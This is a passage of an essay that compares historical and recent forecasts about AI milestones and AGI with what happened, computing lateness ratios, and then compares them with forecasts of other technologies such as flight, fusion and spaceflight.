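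A modern candidate for fulfilling the psychology forecast is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a general language model on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Its predictions also generalised when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

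That is a considerable feat for one program, but the forecast was about most psychological theories. Centaur makes predictions without stating a theory, and researchers would have to study its inner workings to extract one. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, also questioned whether it works like a mind. It could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory where people manage about seven. The 160 experiments mostly concern choices, learning and memory, but a large part of psychology deals with subjects such as personality, friendship and depression, and psychologists still write most of those theories in words.

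### What does this show about AGI?

The founders expected machines to master particular hard tasks first and the whole range of human thought later. This order was almost bound to be right, because a system that could do nearly all intellectual work could also play chess and prove theorems. The founders' defenders sometimes argue that since the first part has happened, the second may too, but getting the order right shows very little about the gap between the milestones and AGI.

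A better argument is that the winning systems have become more general since Deep Blue. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although each game needed its own training. By 2026 the models that proved theorems also wrote software and answered questions about law or medicine. Centaur, too, began as a general language model. One would expect this kind of change on the way to AGI, and it was missing in 1997.

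However, specialized programs still do the work for two of the four milestones, chess and music. Stockfish and the systems that produce most AI music bring machines no closer to AGI than Deep Blue did.

The fast progress in mathematics may also depend on automatic checking, which most work lacks. A computer can tell at once whether a chess game is won or a Lean proof is valid, so a model can practise millions of times and learn from every result. Nobody can check a business plan or a history book that way. Even in mathematics, people had to supply some of the judgement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer check settled whether the proof was valid, but the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists had to devise stronger tests,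 which the proof then passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

AI has also learned to do work that no program can mark as simply right or wrong, such as writing competent essays and legal summaries. But the speed of progress on theorems is probably close to the upper end of what people should expect in other kinds of work.

Another problem for the reply is that, as Mitchell points out, the skills people find easy are often hard for machines. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but extremely hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the parts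 used for algebra have had very little time to evolve.

Household robots still fit the pattern in the autumn of 2025. AI had already won gold at the mathematical Olympiad, which no ten-year-old could have done, but a ten-year-old who could unload a dishwasher would have had the advantage over NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot for which the company 1X had begun taking orders. For chores that NEO had not learned, 1X planned to have an employee steer it by remote control.

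How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI only has to do intellectual work, it does not need robots, and it could exist while AI does the accounts and people still stack the shelves. Some definitions include all economically valuable work, which makes robots essential and Moravec's paradox a reason to expect a longer wait. The paradox is also relevant to purely intellectual work, because a job may look almost fully automated when the hardest part remains, such as noticing that a client has asked the wrong question.

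Rapid progress after one milestone is also weak evidence about how long the next will take. In August 2008, two years after Kramnik's defeat, the program MoGo beat a professional Go player, but only because it ran on a supercomputer and started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage. Programs took another eight years to beat the best Go players, and needed a method that learned from examples instead of relying on search alone. The rapid progress of chess engines might have suggested a much shorter wait. Conversely, the slow progress of computer mathematics until 2023 gave no reason to expect the faster progress of 2026.

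AI researchers have long complained that critics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, so the milestones can never count as evidence of intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, the historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking.

Some critics do move the goalposts, but chess is a bad example of this. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess until programs were generally intelligent, and that such a program might well get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. When Deep Blue first played Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He was right to change his mind, because Deep Blue had shown that chess did not require general intelligence.

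Mathematics is a more awkward case for the critics, since the systems that prove theorems can do much else. Some mathematicians have objected to these systems without disputing that the work is difficult. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complained that nobody had asked OpenAI to do the work and that the company had ignored the norms of research. But a sceptic who said in 2025 that AI would be impressive when it made an original discovery, and who now says that original discoveries need no real intelligence, should explain what has changed. There could be a good explanation. Perhaps it turned out that proofs could be found by enormous amounts of trial and error, as good chess moves could. The sceptic should then name a task that can't be done that way, before a machine attempts it. Hofstadter did this in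 1979, so everyone can agree that he was wrong.

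## How accurate have forecasts about AI been since 1958?

Other AI pioneers, like Simon and Newell, predicted dates for milestones, and some predicted when general intelligence itself would arrive. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have since made hundreds more predictions about AI. Enough of these can now be checked to show in which direction people erred and by how much.

### Early forecasts of general intelligence

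I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave four dates in eleven years, which Muehlhauser traced to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 13 and 30 years. He thought people could then have it design a better machine, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years.

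Good's central date for an ultraintelligent machine slipped by fifteen years, from 1979 to 1994, in eleven years of research. Nobody has built one yet, so the lateness ratios (years elapsed divided by years forecast) are still rising. The 1962 forecast allowed 16 years and 64 have passed, so its ratio is at least 4, as bad as the chess forecast's. The ratio for the 1970 forecast has reached 2.3.

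Marvin Minsky was more cautious at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 years, that forecast was due in 1992, and the ratio of elapsed time to forecast time is now about 2.4.

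The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky, the 1970 prediction of average human intelligence in three to eight years, may be an invention. Mind Matters still cites it, but it comes from a quotation in *Life* magazine that Minsky denied in writing at the time and later called "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The reporter also misspelt the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore too unreliable to use as evidence of how wrong the pioneers were. Minsky later recalled believing that an intelligent system might take anything from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981.

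Muehlhauser also has doubts about Simon's forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving machinery. That seems too generous to Simon, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. Simon's forecast was about what machines would be technically capable of, and it was wrong.

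Good, Minsky and Simon were not typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, asking when computers would reach adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second's in 2022, so about three in five respondents were too early. The largest group could still be right.

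People who published dates were probably more hopeful than their colleagues. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers gave no indication of how long human-level AI would take, and suggests that sceptics had less reason to write about the subject. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the more careful writers, expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs over the next ten or twenty years. He correctly expected little that was spectacular from artificial neural networks in that time.

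Researchers published few forecasts of human-level AI in the two decades after 1970. The collection that Muehlhauser studied includes only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another about inflated expectations. This history weakens argument (d), the argument from unbroken failure, because nearly all the famous failures date from the fifteen years after the Dartmouth workshop.

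### What collections of old predictions show

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

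The predicted years varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without those beyond 2100, according to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh. But Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A common explanation is that a forecast of about twenty years makes the forecaster's work sound important without much risk of embarrassment before retirement. The data did not support another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

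The cluster of forecasts around twenty years is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AGI is twenty years away. If people gave that answer in both 1970 and 2010, it probably comes more from habit than from the state of the technology. Forecasts of one or two years need a different explanation.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, all because they were too early. A forecast of AGI for 1990 failed when 1990 ended without it, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2090 is too late until AGI arrives. Until then, every failed AGI forecast will be one that was too early, even if forecasters are just as likely to predict too late a date.

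Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Both authors accepted the correction, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, attributed the error to a misunderstanding between them about what the data meant. The 2014 follow-up repeats the original claim, so people may still come across it.

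Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each row contains few predictions, but the differences between rows are large. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more, or perhaps because people who think it is a century away don't choose to work on it. The table can't show which explanation is correct, because it records what people expected but not whether they were right.

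Only five of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, so the collection is also weak evidence about how well the founders forecast. He suspected that the sample was biased toward forecasts that were easy for the searchers to find, many of which came through people and a website with ties to the institute. Searchers who knew more people in machine learning might have found forecasts with quite different dates.

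### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids part of this problem because it also reaches researchers who would never publish a date. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the 2016 survey gave this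 an even chance of happening by 2061. That year moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Those dates are less reliable than they look. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fit a curve to each set and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The dates also depend on the question asked, which is a bigger problem. The 2023 survey's other date, 2116, came from asking about every occupation instead of every task, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

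If machines can do every task better than people, they can also do every occupation, so the second event cannot come after the first. Yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Taken as predictions, at least one of the two dates must be wrong by about 35 years or more. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys, along with the possibility that AI optimists are more likely to take part.

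Nobody can score the forecasts for full automation yet, but the surveys also asked about smaller milestones, some of which have arrived. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they had moved the date to 2025, but AI could arguably do it already, and it certainly could by 2024. The lateness ratio for the 2022 forecast is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4, which means the wait was less than half as long as researchers expected.

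The error on mathematics was far larger. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054, a wait of about 29 years. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. The ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is therefore 0.06, or 0.07 if measured to the Riemann hypothesis in November. Chess, by contrast, took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted.

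That comparison overstates the case for fast progress, for the same reason that lists of failed AGI forecasts overstate the case against it. A forecast for 2054 can be proven wrong by 2026 only if the event comes early. The survey's other distant milestones may arrive later than forecast, but nobody will know for decades. The fairest test is a forecast for a fixed date, such as AI's benchmark score at the end of the year, because the forecast can be too high or too low and either error will be visible on that date.

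### Forecasts for fixed dates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, included a few such questions. Its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was closer, which weakens the case for preferring superforecasters on AI because of their record on other subjects. The extinction estimates can't be scored until 2100.

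Epoch AI reviewed a larger test, a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most read an AI newsletter, and about three in four reported some experience in the field. Their timelines were unusually short, with half expecting machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. If such people habitually exaggerate, their forecasts should have been too high.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
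|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the software score to 72% and the mathematics score to 24%, which probably helped them. The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

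Those who expected AGI-like machines by 2030 predicted the next twelve months about as accurately as the rest, so getting those twelve months right doesn't show that a person's date for AGI is right. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect test scores to rise rapidly and still think AGI is far off, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

A panel with more ordinary views forecast less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

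Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the Navier–Stokes proof alone does not show that the panel was badly calibrated. But the panel also underestimated the speed of progress on other questions. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and AI passed it a year early. Todd's forecast of 23% on a competitive programming test was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% a year before the deadline. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours by METR's measure. It could do so in April.

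The institute also misreported one of the panel's forecasts at first. It reported a 23% probability of a scenario with rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could still have answered 23% if they expected colleagues to be confused about it.

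Forecasters on prediction websites were no quicker to foresee the mathematics. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, though, and the question requires AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof, so part of the predicted wait was for peer review. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did foresee it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

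### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, is the boldest detailed forecast of recent years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its first year with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they put the pace at about 75%. At those rates, progress takes about 1.5 and 1.3 times as long as predicted, respectively. The scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, was therefore much more accurate than the forecasts of the 1960s pioneers.

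The forecasts behind the overall figure erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. But OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the leading company.

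Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, so their results call for some caution. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in a 1999 book by Kurzweil, the volunteers found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's self-assessment was very inaccurate. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo published all their predictions and results, and they chose a harsher average than they could have by grouping similar predictions. Counting every prediction equally would have given a pace of 75% or 84%.

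The grades can also change after the event. In February, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was behind the scenario, mainly because the two had lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping a year earlier. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that in November Kokotajlo said this contribution was about five months ahead, based on METR's findings. But METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled depends on assumptions about how hard the tests were. Other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and at 1.1 times there was hardly any acceleration that AI could have caused.

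Todd compared the main groups of forecasters over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months, which is a lateness ratio of between 1 and 3.

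*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a less favorable count. The site tracks prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. It scored one as a success, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad. It scored the other four as failures, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code.

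The two verdicts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extravagant, and marks each as a hit or a miss. A prediction that comes true a month late gets the same mark as one that never comes true. The size of the delay is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a company's leader, but Todd's ratio is only one observer's summary of many statements, some of them vague, rather than an average over a list drawn up in advance.

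### Driverless cars, radiologists and the economy

Forecasts about machines taking over whole jobs have mostly been too early, even in recent years. Geoffrey Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists has not come true after ten years, so its ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 2. AI researchers noticed that driverless car makers also missed their dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' expected dates for most milestones moved earlier, but *Thousand Authors*, a set of course slides on the results, identifies truck driving as the only task whose date moved noticeably later.

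Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and someone still has to do the rest even if a program reads them well. A driverless lorry has to cope with rare situations in which a mistake can kill people, so being right nearly all the time is not enough. Test scores don't measure either obstacle. Hinton may have judged the progress of image recognition quite well and still have been wrong about radiologists.

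Forecasts about AI's economic effects have a similarly mixed record. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a failure. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd, who agreed with them at the time, reports that they were right. But people underestimated how fast AI would spread. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

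Sales of AI have come early, so its practical effects have not all lagged behind its abilities. The replacement of workers has come late, as has any change large enough to show up in national statistics. A definition of AGI that requires machines to have taken over most jobs will therefore give a later date than one based only on what machines can do, and people who use the first definition have better grounds for discounting optimistic forecasts.

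### How the error depends on the task, the horizon and the forecaster

The ratios below cover a range of about seventy to one. "At least" marks events that have not happened yet.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 16 years | At least 64 years | At least 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 years | 39.5 years | About 4 |
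| Minsky, 1967: AI largely solved | 25 years | At least 59 years | At least 2.4 |
| Hinton, 2016: radiologists replaced | 5 years | At least 10 years | At least 2 |
| Company leaders, 2025–26 | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: measurable quantities | Various | Various | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Researchers, 2022: simple Python code | 5 years | 1 to 2 years | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Researchers, 2024: famous mathematics problem | 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |

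No single correction fits all of these forecasts. Multiplying every forecast about AI by 4 would have moved the researchers' date for AI solving a famous mathematics problem from 2054 to about 2141.

Whether a forecast came true early or late depends partly on the kind of task. The forecasts that came true early concern work that a model can do entirely on a computer and that somebody can check, while general intelligence and the replacement of whole professions have taken longer than predicted. The chess forecast is an exception. It came true late even though a game of chess is easy to check, but in 1957 nobody had a rating trend to extrapolate.

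Trends help forecasters most over short periods. The 421 forecasters predicted scores one year ahead on tests that already had known scores, and their median was never off by more than about 20 percentage points. Armstrong and Sotala expected this kind of difference, citing research that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right and badly when they do not. Almost nobody who predicts AGI gets that feedback.

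They also distinguished problems that steady work can solve from problems that need a new insight, and thought that only progress on the first kind could be predicted. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age, they wrote in 2012, hinted that it probably wasn't about to be solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later. The 2012 paper was right that nobody could predict when such a result would come, but "unpredictable" is easily taken to mean "a long way off", and researchers in 2024 may have made that mistake.

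Todd gives a more mundane explanation for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Todd had also misread low scores. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing. Shannon warned in 1963 that people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, which makes their predictions too conservative "more often than not", although the most famous predictions of his own decade were too optimistic.

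Who is forecasting also matters, though less consistently. Researchers working on AGI give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and company leaders give earlier dates than superforecasters. Forecasters with the earliest dates were the most wrong in the 1960s but among the least wrong in 2025 and 2026. A sceptic can fairly reply that someone who always says "soon" will look good whenever progress speeds up. The only way to guard against this is to track the same people through slow and fast periods, but the groups Todd compared have been on record together for less than two years.

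That short period also limits what we can conclude from the recent underestimates. The researchers in the 2024 survey, the expert panel, the superforecasters and Todd all failed to foresee the same surge in AI's mathematical ability. Counting this as four separate failures would repeat the mistake of treating the four 1958 forecasts as independent, but would bias the conclusion towards short timelines.

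## How accurate were pioneers and forecasters of other technologies?

People were forecasting aeroplanes, atomic power and space travel long before anyone forecast AI, and the target dates of most of those forecasts have passed. Some of the evidence about their accuracy consists of stories about famous inventors, and the rest comes from researchers who collected and scored dozens or hundreds of old forecasts.

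### What pioneers said about their own technologies

The best-known forecast by an inventor seems to have been far too pessimistic. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, after a discouraging summer of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Hardly anyone in 1901 knew more about flying machines than Wilbur did. However, he was recalling the remark seven years later, and a later biography of the brothers gives the figure as a thousand years.

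Nuclear physicists made the same kind of mistake. In 1933, Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", as Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), and the first reactor ran nine years later. Rutherford was right about the nuclear reactions known at the time, which used far more energy than they released. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938.

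Even then Enrico Fermi, who would build the first reactor, doubted that a chain reaction in uranium would work. Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten per cent. That estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, since things with a ten per cent chance do happen, but it was low, and Fermi himself succeeded less than four years later.

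Forecasts about space travel erred in both directions, sometimes from the same person. In February 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, a science fiction writer and early promoter of spaceflight, suggested in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* that in perhaps half a century a satellite could stay above one point on the Earth and relay signals. The first such satellite was launched in 1964. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, according to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. By 1983 only two landers had worked there for more than a few seconds.

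The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun predicted in *Collier's* magazine in 1952 that a space station would orbit the Earth within 10 or 15 years. He envisioned a rotating wheel about 75 metres across. The Soviet Union launched the first station, a much smaller cylinder, in 1971.

Fusion is the standard example of a technology that never arrives. Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, predicted at a United Nations conference in August 1955 that a way to control fusion would be found within two decades, and that it would solve the world's energy problems for good. No power station runs on fusion yet. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, though the lasers themselves had used far more.

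The Human Genome Project, by contrast, finished early. In 1990 its planners allowed fifteen years to read all human DNA, and they announced success in April 2003. But about 8% of the sequence was still missing, and researchers didn't fill in most of that until 2022.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: powered flight | 50 years | December 1903 | 0.05 |
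| Rutherford, 1933: atomic power | None given; "moonshine" | First reactor, December 1942 | None |
| Fermi, 1939: chain reaction in uranium | None given; 10% chance | December 1942 | None |
| Clarke, 1945: satellite fixed above one point | About 50 years | August 1964 | 0.4 |
| Von Braun, 1952: space station | 10 to 15 years | April 1971 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Bhabha, 1955: fusion power | 20 years | No power station by the end of 2026 | At least 3.6 |
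| Human Genome Project, 1990 | 15 years | April 2003, or 2022 with the gaps filled | 0.8 or 2.1 |

The ratios of actual to predicted wait range from one twentieth to almost four, about as wide a spread as for AI forecasts. The genome planners had an advantage over Bhabha because biologists could already read short stretches of DNA in 1990. Most of the job was to do it faster and more cheaply, and the planners could watch the cost fall. In 1955 nobody knew how to hold a hot enough gas together for long enough, and each solution revealed another way for the gas to escape.

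*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes exceptions. Wireless telephony succeeded on a scale that surprised even some of its inventors and promoters, and people had earlier underestimated computers. A fair list of pioneers' forecasts would therefore include errors in both directions, but we can't tell from seven well-known cases how common each kind is.

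### The inventors nobody remembers

We know what Wilbur Wright said in 1901 because he flew in 1903. In 1863, forty years before that flight, enthusiasts in Paris founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flight, and a British aeronautical society followed in 1866. Any member of the Paris society who expected a piloted aeroplane within ten years was wrong by a factor of four, the same as Simon and Newell on chess, but few people today know who the members were or what they expected.

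Leaving out pioneers whose technologies never worked makes pioneers look more reliable than they were. Suppose the founders of twenty technologies each promise success within ten years. Five technologies arrive on time, five take thirty years, and ten never work. A historian who studies only the technologies that eventually worked will find that half the founders were right, when only a quarter of all twenty were.

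In 1901 nobody could have known which inventors would succeed, so anyone deciding whether to believe the Wrights had to treat them as one hopeful team among many, most of which failed. A base rate taken from inventors who succeeded is too favourable for judging an inventor whose machine does not work yet.

Striking anecdotes are also more likely to survive than dull ones. People repeat Wright's remark because he disproved it himself. If he had correctly told Orville that they needed another two or three years, nobody would quote him. Pessimistic inventors who gave up on machines that would never have flown are as forgotten as the optimistic ones. Wright, Rutherford and Fermi are therefore poor evidence that experts usually expect too little of their own fields.

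Both effects make technologies seem to have arrived earlier, relative to predictions, than they typically did, which favours anyone who argues that a new technology is close. Popular lists of flying cars and fusion reactors that never came are also selective, but they favour sceptics. Choosing the list of forecasts before looking at how they turned out avoids both biases.

### The Year 2000 and the Delphi panels

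In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge all of them.

The panel's eight members had experience in a range of scientific fields. Each rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% were accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and television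 broadcasts direct from satellites to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosions for mining.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They gave some innovations on a separate, less likely list up to a five in six chance. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the hundred main forecasts higher odds than that, and so were hugely overconfident. A reader who believed the book would have expected twice as many successes, although a 45% hit rate is not bad for thirty-year forecasts.

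Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in the other eight fields, such as health, transport and aerospace. Albright suggests this is because computing power was already growing steadily and becoming cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kahn and Wiener did well in 1967 at forecasting the spread of computers and communications, but that does not count as a success for AI forecasting. Minsky made his over-optimistic forecast of machine intelligence the same year. Cheaper computers made it easy to foresee that businesses would use them everywhere, but nobody had a trend for predicting how much intelligence the extra computing power would produce.

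Three years before *The Year 2000*, the RAND Corporation asked 82 experts about subjects including medicine, space, automation and control of the weather. The study, published as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), used what became known as the Delphi method. Experts give their estimates anonymously, the organisers circulate a summary of the reasons behind the extreme answers, and everybody answers again. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks best.

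Forecasters have used the method thousands of times since, but there is no reliable estimate of how many of the original study's predictions came true. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) says that many did and gives examples such as artificial organs, but almost any long list of forecasts includes some successes.

In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes how, years after a 1969 Delphi forecast, researchers asked the contributors to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Evidently, consensus among experts does not remove an error that most of them share.

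### Forecasts with a date

Albright's judges assessed whether something had happened by 2000, so their scores cannot show how late a failed forecast was. A team working for the American defence department measured timing directly. It started with 310 forecasts that it could check against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A 2012 extension drew on 300 documents from government, industry and universities, and checked 1,055 forecasts.

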